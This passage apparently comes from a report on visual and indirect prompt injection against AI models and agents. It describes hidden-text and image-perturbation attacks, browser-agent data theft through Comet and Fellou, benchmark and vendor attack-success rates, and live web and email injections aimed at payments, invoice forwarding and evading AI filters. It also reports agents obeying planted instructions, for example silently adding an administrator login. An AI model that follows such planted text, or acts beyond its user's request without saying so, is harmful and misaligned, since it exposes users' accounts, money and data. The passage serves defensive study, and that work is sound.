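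An attack counted as a success when a model reported the hidden words in the shrunken picture but not in the original. With a very severe reduction in size, the success rate averaged 59% and varied little between the four models. With three milder reductions, the average fell to 18%, 7% and 6%.

These rates also measure only how often the models could report the hidden text when asked what text they saw. When the researchers put the pictures into web pages and gave an agent a task, the hidden instruction changed its behaviour in only about 4% of cases. This is much less alarming than 59%, but it could still matter if an attacker can reach thousands of agents.

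The study doesn't show whether Google's products are still vulnerable, because Zhao and colleagues did the shrinking of the pictures themselves. They also used the models' answers to judge whether the words were hidden at full size, and they don't claim that people would miss them.

### Words in plain view of the model

An attacker has less need to hide the words in an image from a user who is unlikely to open it. A software developer who points a coding agent at a public code repository, for example, may not look at every image in it. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports that the security company DeepKeep carried out an attack of this kind, which it calls InkJect.

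The attacker needs only an image in a repository that the agent will read, not access to the model or the developer's computer. In DeepKeep's test, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website. The model followed the instruction in the image and also added a members' login with an administrator account, which would give the attacker control of the site. The model didn't mention the addition.

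DeepKeep says the attack affected GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the text was white on white and some was skewed, so security filters that use OCR missed it, but the models could still read it. The company also says that models that openly refused an instruction in ordinary text followed it when it came in an image. It disclosed the findings to OpenAI and Anthropic.

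The login test is a plausible and worrying example, but it's hard to judge how often the attack works. Davison writes that success rates varied between models but doesn't give the figures, and a single success could have followed many failures. DeepKeep also sells protection against this kind of attack.

Its claim that images get past models' defences more easily than text does conflicts with other research. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), published by Meta, says that text attacks can succeed almost every time, whereas earlier image attacks were substantially less effective at making leading commercial models do serious harm. One difficulty is that a harmful tool call often needs exactly the right function name and arguments. The paper then presents a new image attack that adapts to the model.

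Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A coding agent already writes code, so DeepKeep's image only had to make it write more, and there are many acceptable ways to program a login page. When an attack requires one precisely worded tool call, fewer outputs would make it succeed. Trail of Bits' theft of calendar data shows that an image can trigger a tool call, but not how often this happens.

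Concealment also makes written instructions less reliable. In one experiment, *Image-based Prompt Injection* took the eight instructions that had worked at least 90% of the time and tested them again in small type. At the largest size in this experiment, 303 of 800 attempts (38%) succeeded. At a slightly smaller size, 214 (27%) did. When the researchers blended the letters into the picture behind them, no version succeeded more than 10% of the time.

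An image can convey an instruction without letters. NVIDIA's security researchers used rows of ordinary pictures that a model can interpret as a rebus, a puzzle in which drawings stand for words. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes such pictures leading a model to run commands on files. The pictures are fully visible, but a person might not recognise them as an instruction, and OCR cannot extract the instruction because they contain no letters.

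### Signs in front of a camera

A robot or drone that uses a multimodal model can pick up instructions from text in its surroundings. Without any access to the software, anyone could put up a sign where the camera will see it, and the model would receive the words as part of the scene. If the model followed them, the result might be a wrong turn or an unsafe landing rather than stolen data.

A sign is readable text in a picture, so the attack could work for the same reason as InkJect. But success rates for image files are a poor guide to how often signs would work, because an attacker who prepares a file controls every pixel, while distance, glare and motion change how a sign looks to a camera. These changes would probably ruin a shrinking attack, which depends on exact pixels, but large, plain lettering should survive much better. DeepKeep's results with skewed text also suggest that an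 OCR filter might fail to read a sign seen from an angle when the model still can.

A delivery robot may need to read a house number or a notice that a path is closed, so developers can't solve this by having the model ignore all signs. It is safer to decide in advance what a sign may influence. For example, a closure notice could reasonably make a robot stop and ask for help, but it shouldn't be able to give the robot a new destination.

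### Perturbations without white-box access

Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed the parameters of the model they attacked, but much of the later research does not require them. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume no inside knowledge of the target and 16 assume white-box access. A common approach is to develop the perturbation on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

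Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Xidian University in China applied this approach in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*. Earlier perturbations mostly changed how a model interpreted the picture, but the model still answered the user's question. Yang and colleagues wanted the picture to change which question the model answered. In most tests, a successful perturbation made the model respond as if the user had asked which animal was in the picture and the picture showed an animal the attacker had chosen, such as a sheep.

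The tests covered six open models and three collections of pictures. On average, the model did the attacker's task in 66% of cases, compared with 41% for the best of four earlier methods. Two features of the test design make the new method look more effective than it would be in a real attack. The average uses whichever source model gave the best results for each target, and a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which one to choose. The attacker also knew the user's exact question, which someone who posts a picture online would have to guess.

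Five of the six models date from 2023. On Qwen2.5-VL, the only newer one, the attack succeeded in 13%, 29% and 21% of cases on the three collections, even though the researchers had developed the perturbations on its predecessor. Earlier methods did better on the first two collections, with the best reaching 21% and 56%. In the collection for which Yang and colleagues discuss this, perturbations developed on less similar models worked on Qwen2.5-VL only about a tenth of the time. None of the six was a closed commercial model, and an attack counted as successful when the model gave a wrong answer, not when it took an action.

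The researchers attribute their success partly to targeting the model's middle layers, where it combines the picture with the question. Their own comparison only weakly supports this. On one model, targeting the middle layers succeeded 90% of the time, the early layers 89% and the final layers 87%, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The stronger result is that a picture can change which task a model performs while the user's question stays the same.

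Some attacks combine perturbations with text. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) placed very faint text over a picture and added a perturbation that pushed the model's interpretation of the image towards the instruction. They report better results than earlier methods against several closed commercial models. SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes* describes related work by Cisco researchers, who made images containing text too degraded for a person to read but clear enough for a model to follow. Such attacks might overcome the low success rates of blended text, and they make it unsafe to assume that text is harmless because people can't read it.

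### Which checks can find each kind

A check has to examine the picture the model receives and look for the right thing in it. The table below compares four checks against the three main kinds of attack.

| Check | Words written in the picture | Words that appear after shrinking | Perturbation without words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person views the original | Usually finds them, unless they are tiny or faint | Usually misses them | May notice odd patches, but no instruction |
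| OCR reads the original | Often finds them, but can miss skewed text | Usually misses them | Finds nothing |
| OCR reads the version sent to the model | Often finds them, but can miss skewed text | Should find them if they are clear | Finds nothing |
| Software compares the picture at several sizes | Finds little difference | Finds many of them | Uncertain |

Zhao and colleagues built ScaleGuard, a check of the last type, which looks for pictures whose meaning changes with their size. It reduced the success rate of their attack from 61% to 24%. When the attacker had one round to adapt to the defence, ScaleGuard reduced the success rate from 43% to 15% and rejected none of the matched clean pictures. Five general-purpose methods of altering pictures before the model read them gave little protection.

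Altering the picture works better against perturbations, because these attacks depend on fine detail. Yang and colleagues found that JPEG compression, which discards some of that detail, reduced the attacks' success rate to between 6% and 25% on the five older models. SmoothVLM did better, keeping the rate below 10% on every model tested. It hides random parts of the picture, gets an answer for each altered copy and combines the answers. The attackers in these tests had not tailored their perturbations to either defence, so the figures probably overstate the protection against attackers who do.

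None of these methods would reliably catch a rebus or a sign. General detectors, which look for evidence of injection in any kind of input, may catch some of the instructions these methods miss, but limits on the agent's actions don't depend on detecting the instruction. A confirmation request before each email would have given the user in the Gemini CLI demonstration a chance to stop the theft. Confirmation requests would have helped DeepKeep's developer less, because the developer had asked the agent to write code and would have expected it to change files. Someone would have had to read the code to find the extra login.

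## Web pages and screenshots read by browser agents

DeepKeep's developer could have read the agent's code before putting the website online. People who let an agent browse the web rarely get to check its actions first, because the agent follows links, fills in forms and opens accounts as it goes. Some of these agents are built into a browser and others run as an extension. Computer-use agents operate a browser or a whole desktop, often by looking at screenshots. An agent may read a page's text, a picture of the page or both, so hidden text and instructions in images can reach it.

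People other than a website's owner can also put an injection on it. Google's list of likely places, quoted in a 9to5Google article on agent features in Chrome, includes user reviews and iframes, which are pages embedded in other pages, as adverts often are.

### Comet and Fellou

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, disclosed attacks on 21 October 2025 against two browsers with built-in agents, Fellou and Comet, the latter made by the AI search company Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

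Comet lets a user take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison describes Brave's demonstration of an attack on this feature. The page showed a picture, and the user asked who the author was. The picture contained an instruction, in text too faint for a person to notice, to look up the email address in the user's Perplexity account and send it to an outside website. Comet gave the model this text together with the question, without distinguishing one from the other, and the assistant followed the instruction.

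Chaikin and Sahib couldn't tell how the model received the words in the picture, because Comet's code isn't public. They suspect OCR, which would at least give Perplexity extracted text that it could filter or label as untrusted.

Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed a visible one. The user only had to ask the agent to go to the attacker's page. Fellou then sent the page's visible text to the model along with the request, even though the user hadn't asked for a summary or any other help with the page. The instruction told the agent to get the subject line of the user's latest email and pass it to the attacker's site, and the agent opened the user's Gmail to get it. Willison considers this even worse than the attack on Comet. A user could have read the instruction on the screen but had little time to react, because the model received it as soon as the page loaded.

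The agents acted with whatever access the user had, so they could reach much more than an email address and a subject line. Chaikin and Sahib list banks, healthcare providers, corporate systems, email and cloud storage among the accounts such an attack could reach if the user is logged in.

Brave reported the problem to Fellou on 20 August 2025, 62 days before publication, and to Perplexity on 1 October, 20 days before. Both periods are shorter than the 90 days researchers often allow. Chaikin and Sahib don't say what either company did in response, and Willison could not tell from their post whether either had fixed the problem. Brave withheld details of another vulnerability, in the browser Opera Neon, when asked to.

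Brave had a commercial reason to publicise these flaws, since it has more than 100 million users and was planning agent features of its own. But Chaikin and Sahib call agentic browsing "inherently dangerous" until the whole industry finds better protections, and that warning also applies to Brave's planned features. The larger limitation is that they report no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attacks were possible but not how often they worked.

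The underlying weakness had been known for more than two years. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues used a page open in the user's browser to steer Bing Chat. That assistant had to persuade the user to click a link, whereas Comet and Fellou could open the link themselves.

### Why the user's login matters

Browsers have long used the same-origin policy, which generally stops code from one origin from reading data belonging to another. An origin is the combination of a protocol, a domain and a port (a number that identifies a service on a server). Suppose a user is logged in to Gmail in one tab and opens an attacker's page in another. Gmail identifies the user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to each request it sends to Gmail. The attacker's page can link to Gmail, but the browser stops the page's code from reading the inbox.

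The same-origin policy restricts only code, so a person can still read an email in one tab and type its contents into a form in another. A browser agent needs the same freedom for useful tasks, such as checking a calendar before booking a hotel.

In the Fellou attack, the agent read instructions in the text of a web page and opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in. The next instruction was to visit the attacker's site with an email's subject line included in the web address. The page needed no code that accessed Gmail, and the browser allows its user to take each of these steps. The private data would pass from one site to the other through the model's input, where the same-origin policy doesn't apply.

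Chaikin and Sahib say this makes the policy "irrelevant". They are right about anything that passes through the agent, but the claim is slightly too broad because the policy still blocks ordinary malicious code, including code on the same page.

Screenshots also remove the separation between content from different origins. If a news site shows an advert in an iframe from another origin, the browser keeps the advert's code away from the article, but a screenshot merges the two into one picture. Unless the application adds its own labels, the model cannot reliably distinguish the news site's pixels from the advertiser's.

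Until there are better protections, Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers isolate agentic browsing from regular browsing, and that agents open websites or read emails only when the user explicitly asks. If Fellou's agent had worked in a separate session with no Gmail login, it would have reached a sign-in page instead of an inbox. In Comet, the user had asked a question about a picture, so requiring an explicit request to open websites should have kept the assistant off the account page.

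Isolation makes an agent less useful. If it isn't logged in to anything, it can't answer the user's email or manage a booking, which are among the main reasons to have an agent.

### Controlled tests from 2025

*VPI-Bench* (2025) is a set of 306 test cases for visual prompt injection, in which the malicious instruction is part of what the agent sees on the screen. The cases cover Amazon, Booking, the BBC, Messenger and email, and the benchmark distinguishes computer-use agents from browser-use agents. Its simulated attacker knows nothing about the user or how the agent works, which makes it a fair model of a stranger who leaves an instruction on a page for an agent to find. The tests track each attack to its consequences, such as an unauthorised action or a leak of private information.

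Every agent in the study was vulnerable. Browser-use agents often carried out the malicious instruction without resistance. Computer-use agents were sometimes more cautious, but attacks on them still succeeded at high rates. Some agents completed only part of the attacker's task. The benchmark also counts this as a security failure, which is reasonable because an agent that opens a private file and then stops has still accessed data it shouldn't have.

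The agents often failed to recognise attacks, especially in email. One likely reason is that emails often ask the reader to do something, so a malicious request stands out less there than in a BBC article.

The researchers also tested injections that appeared early and late in the user's task, and the attacks were highly effective at both points.

*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University paper also known as *WebInject*, studied an attack on agents that choose their actions from screenshots. The attacker changes a page's source code so that the browser draws some pixels slightly differently. When the agent takes a screenshot, this perturbation, rather than any written words, pushes the model towards a specific action the attacker has chosen.

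The attacker has to search for the right perturbation, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did for their pictures. The usual method calculates how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the model's output, then adjusts the pixels accordingly. With a picture file, the attacker can trace this calculation from the model back to the file. With a web page, the browser and screen first convert the page's pixels into the screenshot's pixels. This step is not differentiable, so the attacker can't trace the calculation back to the page. Wang and colleagues report that their attack overcame this obstacle, was highly effective on several collections of web pages and did significantly better than earlier attacks.

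The two studies assume very different attackers. Anyone who can get content in front of the agent might attempt an attack like those in *VPI-Bench*. The Duke attack requires control of the page's source, which the owner of a malicious site or someone who has broken into a legitimate one would have, but someone who can only post a review would not. Searching for a perturbation also normally requires white-box access. Against most commercial models, an attacker would have to rely on a perturbation transferring from an open model, and Yang and colleagues' results on Qwen2.5-VL suggest that it often wouldn't. The advantage of the Duke attack is that the page contains no instruction for a person or an OCR filter to find.

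Simpler attacks can also mislead an agent. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026), a survey, groups these studies under "environment injection", along with work by Zhang and colleagues on pop-ups that steer computer-use agents towards unsafe clicks, and by Liao and colleagues on pages designed to make web agents disclose private information. A pop-up needs no hidden text and exploits the agent's need to deal with pop-ups to complete its task.

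These experiments still show how the attacks work, but they tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are poor evidence of how often a current agent would fail.

### What Anthropic's tests show

For newer models, the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's system cards, which report its safety tests for each model. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows that an attack's success can depend heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, an attack on the model in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When Anthropic tested the attack on the model operating a system through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

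Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, did far better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results, gives figures for three models on the same tests. "Extended thinking" means the model reasons more before it acts, and safeguards are protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

| Attack success rate | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, one attempt, extended thinking | 12.0% | 17.8% | 0.43% |
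| Computer use, one attempt, standard thinking | 14.4% | 20.0% | 0.39% |
| Browser use, no safeguards | 55.41% | 80.41% | 0.68% |
| Browser use, with safeguards | 4.05% | 7.43% | 0.00% |

Numbers can be compared within each row, but not between the computer-use and browser rows, because those tests used different attacks and may have counted success differently. The results therefore don't show that Opus 4.6 is four times as vulnerable in a browser as on a desktop.

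Mythos Preview's browser rate without safeguards reflects one successful attack in 148 cases. If the other models faced the same 148 cases, attackers beat Opus 4.6 in 119 of them without safeguards and in 11 with them. Most of Opus 4.6's protection therefore came from outside the model, and a developer who used it without Anthropic's safeguards would have had a much less secure agent. Opus 4.6 also did worse than Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, in every row, which fits CAISI's finding that more capable models are not consistently harder to hijack.

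Anthropic reported no successful attacks on the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder, which suggested that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers. Anthropic says that Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use.

Zero successful attacks is an excellent result, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the true rate is zero. If each scenario counts as one independent try, a model against which 1% of such attacks succeed would still have about a 27% chance of a perfect score (0.99^129 ≈ 0.27). Several attempts per scenario would make the evidence stronger. The Decoder also describes the near-immunity as applying to Anthropic's own software, so another company's browser agent might do worse with the same model. The 129 scenarios also differ from the 148 in the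 earlier test, so the two results can't be used to rank Opus 5 against Mythos Preview.

A broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, which isn't limited to browsers, does allow some comparisons between models. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Small gaps probably mean little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that the Fable and Mythos versions are the same underlying model with different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity, so the difference between 2.6% and 2.8% may be noise. The larger improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is more convincing.

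In a security test, the attacker's persistence matters as much as the number of scenarios. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. This is a harder test than a fixed list of old attacks.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also attacks its own models automatically, using GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections. In August 2026 it published results for three versions of GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time.

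In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and 99.99% of direct ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The other 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. If OpenAI used the same attacks as in August, their success rate against Sol fell by about a quarter. If the October attacks were harder, the improvement was larger, and if they were easier, there may have been none.

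Either way, indirect attacks remain much more successful than direct ones. Vulnerability to indirect attacks is the more serious weakness for a browser agent, because the pages it visits may be malicious, while its user normally isn't.

OpenAI's percentages aren't specific to browser use. Indirect attacks can arrive in emails, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses as well as web pages, and a single average could hide large differences between them. TechRepublic also notes that the figures measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. Comparing GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% with Opus 5's zero in the browser or Opus 5's 2.0% in Gray Swan's test therefore doesn't show which company's agent is safer.

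The tests have become more demanding. OpenAI measured GPT-5.2's resistance to known attacks that arrived through connectors (links to outside services) and function calls, but CAISI found that a test of known attacks can badly understate how well a new one would work.

Google has published less that outsiders can compare. When it added computer use to Gemini 3.5 Flash, it said it had trained the model specifically to resist prompt injection. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* notes that Google published no research or attack test results to support this. For Chrome, Google has described a second Gemini model that approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. The design is sensible because it could stop an agent from opening the user's inbox without being asked, but buyers can't tell from a description how often it fails.

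All these rates were measured on models that already have successors. Someone choosing an agent now should look for the same measurements in the newest documents, including the prompt-injection section of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra. The useful entries state the setting, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on.

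### How a low rate adds up

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Mythos Preview's computer-use rate of 0.43% per attempt is low enough to sound negligible, so it makes a good example. Under the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues applied to repeated tries, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0043)^100 = 1 − 0.9957^100 ≈ 1 − 0.65 = 0.35,

or about 35%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
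|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43% |
| 10 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 200 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% |

The calculation assumes independence: every attempt has the same 0.43% chance, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. Real attempts don't behave like this, as Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 show. With a 17.8% chance per attempt, independence predicts at least one success in about 86% of cases after only 10 attempts, and in practically all of them after 200. VentureBeat reports that the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. (Those percentages are what 11 and 8 successes out of 14 would give, so the test may have covered very few scenarios.)

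The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, as in CAISI's repeated hijacking tasks. At the extreme, if Mythos Preview always failed in 0.43% of scenarios and never failed in the rest, an attacker who repeated the same attempt 100 times would still succeed in only 0.43% of scenarios. If the chance of success varies between scenarios but stays fixed within each one, the success rate after 100 attempts must lie between 0.43% and 35%. An attacker who learns from each failure could exceed 35%, because later attempts would be more likely to succeed than the first.

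Gray Swan's 2.0% for Opus 5 already covers 15 attempts, so applying the formula to it as if it were the rate for a single attempt would greatly overestimate the risk.

An attacker can also use a malicious page to target many agents instead of repeatedly targeting the same person, and researchers have found such pages on the public web. If 10,000 agents visited a page and had an average 0.43% chance of following its instruction, the expected number of hijacked agents would be 43. Unlike the figures in the table, this expected number doesn't assume that the visits are independent. If the visits are closely linked, for instance because every agent runs the same model and sees the same page, the likely outcomes are more extreme. Nearly all of the agents might resist the instruction, or a very large number might follow it at once.

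## Hidden text in web pages and emails: attacks found in real use

Researchers created most of the attacks described so far, and their tests can't show which attacks agents face in real use. Evidence about that comes mainly from security companies that scan web pages and emails for their customers. News coverage often mixes these companies' findings with flaws that researchers reported before any known criminal use.

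### EchoLeak, a flaw with no known victims

The best-known flaw of this sort is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers an employee's questions by searching the company's emails, chats and files and passing the relevant passages to a model. Aim showed that a stranger could exploit the flaw by emailing an employee an injection. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search could retrieve both that email and confidential material. The model then followed the injection and wrote its answer in a form that sent the confidential material outside the company.

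EchoLeak didn't require the employee to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft rated it critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The score measures how much damage an attack could do, so it is not evidence that anyone carried one out. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

Like the attacks Brave disclosed on Comet and Fellou, EchoLeak worked against a commercial product but has no known victim. Darktrace, an email security company, describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, which was found in September 2025 and could leak personal data through a ChatGPT agent connected to the user's email. OpenAI has since fixed it.

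An injection on a live web page or in a delivered email shows that somebody attempted an attack. Showing that the attack worked requires a record of what an agent did after reading the injection, and usually only the agent's owner or provider has one. Showing that it caused a loss requires evidence of a victim or a payment. Companies that scan web pages and emails can find attempts, but they rarely see how agents respond.

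### Web pages that give orders to AI

Palo Alto Networks, which sells web filtering and other security products, published a study of such attempts in March 2026. Its research team, Unit 42, searched data that the company's products had collected for web pages containing injections. The study describes twelve examples in detail, as well as a scam advertisement that the company first reported in December 2025.

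The advertisement sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page instructed any AI system reviewing the advert to approve it. One page contained 24 injections, which its author had labelled by method in the code. Palo Alto Networks found this attempt to bypass AI ad review. Its study has a heading that calls it the first real-world "bypass", but the company says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an ad checker in service.

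Several of the twelve examples were attempts to get money. One tried to make an agent buy a subscription, another tried to make it buy a pair of running shoes, a third asked for a donation, and a fourth asked for $5,000 to be sent to a PayPal account. An imitation of a betting site contained text presenting it as the only trusted source. In other examples, a job seeker wanted AI screeners to rate the candidate as extremely qualified, a spa wanted only good reviews, and text on one website asked for the same word to be repeated five million times.

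The study gives percentages for its detections but no totals, so a reader can't tell whether it is based on dozens of pages or many thousands.

| Aim of the injection | Share of detections |
|---|---|
| Make the AI produce irrelevant output | 28.6% |
| Destroy data | 14.2% |
| Get harmful content past an AI moderator | 9.5% |
| Stop an AI from processing the page | 8.1% |
| Promote a malicious site in search results | 8.1% |
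| Make an unauthorised payment | 6.2% |
| Other aims | 24.8% |

The figure for moderators is 9.5% in the study's text but 5.5% in its chart. The text is probably right, because the chart's segments add up to 99.5% with the higher figure and 95.5% with the lower one.

Palo Alto Networks had little visibility into which injections succeeded, so it sorted them and rated their severity by what their writers asked for. Data destruction's second place therefore reflects requests, whether or not they succeeded. One injection rated "critical" is a single line telling an AI to delete its database. Another comes from a page that also demands an end to data scraping, the automated copying of websites. A third is a copyright notice at the foot of a personal website, with a request for a company's contact data. Annoyed website owners, rather than criminals, probably wrote at least some of these, and an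 agent that only summarises pages has no database to delete.

An agent would need quite specific permissions to carry out most of the serious actions on the list. For example, the $5,000 request threatens only an agent that can make payments without asking its user. The scam advertisement is an exception, because approving ads is an ad checker's whole job and the attack requires no other permission.

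Plain, visible text was the most common way of delivering the injections, at 37.8%, often in a footer that few people read. Software that looks for mismatches between a page's code and its visible text would miss these. In 85.2% of cases the attacker used what the study calls social engineering, such as claiming special authority or presenting the request as a security update or a compliance check. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking partly by style.

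Palo Alto Networks concludes that criminals are "actively" weaponising the technique. Of its examples, the scam advertisement and the fake betting site support this, but only as attempts, since the study doesn't document any agent that obeyed. Counting attempts also requires some judgement, because a search for pages that address AI agents would find the study itself, which opens with a note asking agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

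### A licence fee of three dollars

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler also tested what agents did with the pages it found. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. The first used a website posing as the documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code. Its owner filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with the library would be likely to find it. Hidden text on the page presented a $3 payment as a routine step towards getting a developer's key. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and would receive a worthless key in return.

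The same person or group had ten repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, each linked to a similar website. Their names suggest tools for restaurant bookings, visa applications and free images, which are jobs people might hand to an agent.

Zscaler built an agent with a web browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 different models in an isolated test environment with no real money. Four models (15%) paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler reports only whether each model paid, not how often, so the 15% is not an attack success rate. It also doesn't mean that 15% of agents in use would pay, because people don't use the 26 models equally and many agents have no payment tool.

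The second campaign imitated DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told models that the imitation was the official site and should come first in search results. Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the 26 models which addresses they trusted. The answers depended on what else the models had read:

- With the real DeBank site among the material, no model accepted the fake.
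- With other web sources but not the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted it.
- With only the fake page, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

An agent that checks a known official address would therefore have been much harder to fool. Zscaler counts two failures out of 26, but they occurred in different tests, so no single test had a failure rate above one in 26.

Zscaler's results show that real pages can manipulate some models in a test, which is more than Palo Alto Networks showed. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", but the money in the test wasn't real. The closest evidence of a loss is that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments. According to SC Media, none was for the small amount that the page requested, and Zscaler suspects that the owner had used the wallet in earlier attacks. Even a payment of that exact amount wouldn't have proved that an agent made it, because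 the site showed the same payment options to human visitors, and a developer could have fallen for it without an agent's help.

OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, reports that the campaigns caused financial losses, although Zscaler had found only an attempted theft. The summary is marked as AI-generated, and the monitor's pages warn readers not to treat their content as the organisation's official view. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database would record the attempt as a completed theft.

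The fee may be deliberately small. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that amounts of $1 to $5 may avoid fraud alerts and fit within an agent's typical spending limit. If so, a spending limit would reduce the damage from each payment but wouldn't stop the scam, and the attacker would need to trick a great many agents to earn much.

### Emails with two readers

An attacker can send an email straight to a chosen inbox instead of waiting for an agent to visit a web page. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on a campaign that the email security company Barracuda described on 7 October 2026. Phishing emails are meant to trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, and these also contained hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant.

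The sample that Barracuda analysed looked like internal mail. It came from a public-sector domain, the sender's address matched the recipient's, and it had a good spam score. The email included a password-protected attachment and the password to open it. Security software often can't inspect a locked file, so the attachment could steal the reader's login details or install malicious software if opened. An AI assistant that followed the email's hidden text would present the message as genuine or urgent in its inbox summary, drawing the attention of a reader who might otherwise overlook it.

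As with Bing Chat in 2023, the attack can work even if the assistant has no dangerous tools, as long as the user believes what it says. The user still has to open the attachment, but now a program they trust has advised them to.

Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Barracuda's other real-world examples include an invoice email with hidden text meant to make the AI's summary mention a change to a supplier's bank details. Another is poisoned documentation that could make a coding assistant add a line of password-stealing code to a login program. Mascellino's article describes what the text was meant to do but gives no instance of an assistant obeying it.

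Two weeks later, Sublime Security, which also sells email protection, found a campaign aimed at agents that can do more than summarise. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes in detail the emails, which Sublime observed on 22 October. They contained invoices for around $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's organisation, invented an earlier email exchange, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. Most recipients were financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts.

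All of that is ordinary invoice fraud. The attacker also added a hidden instruction to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to an address at the target's own company that appeared to handle bills. An agent that obeyed would have sent a false invoice to the place where the company's staff or software expected to find real ones, and the invoice would have come from the controller's mailbox instead of a stranger's. The agent would not have paid anyone or leaked any data.

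The request is more dangerous than it sounds because companies may well allow an email agent to forward invoices, and a user who has to approve each step might approve this one without checking it closely. One paid invoice would also bring in about as much as 29,000 of the three-dollar fees in the web scam Zscaler described.

Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the injection and advised the user to report it. Trent doesn't mention any model forwarding the email, though a model asked only to summarise it may have been unable to forward it. Trent also doesn't say how many emails were sent or how many companies were targeted, and reports no payment. Trent expects the method to spread because criminals copy techniques that work, but there is no public evidence so far that this one has worked.

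### Hidden text aimed at security filters

The October campaign was unusual even among the attacks Sublime sees. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injections Sublime was seeing in real emails were instead trying to make AI security tools classify a malicious email as safe. If such an attack works, the email reaches the inbox, but a person still has to fall for it.

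Sublime Security's page *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "direct" injection for text meant to make an email agent take an action, and "indirect" for text meant to change a security tool's verdict. In the usual terminology both are indirect, so a reader could mistake Sublime's June remark about "indirect" attacks for a finding about hijacked assistants, when it is about spam filters.

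The filter attack dates back to at least September 2025. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice, sent on 6 September, that contained hidden instructions to classify it as harmless. The security company StrongestLayer found it. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* covers a phishing email about expiring Gmail passwords that also contained hidden text, but the researcher who analysed it could not be certain that the text was meant as an injection.

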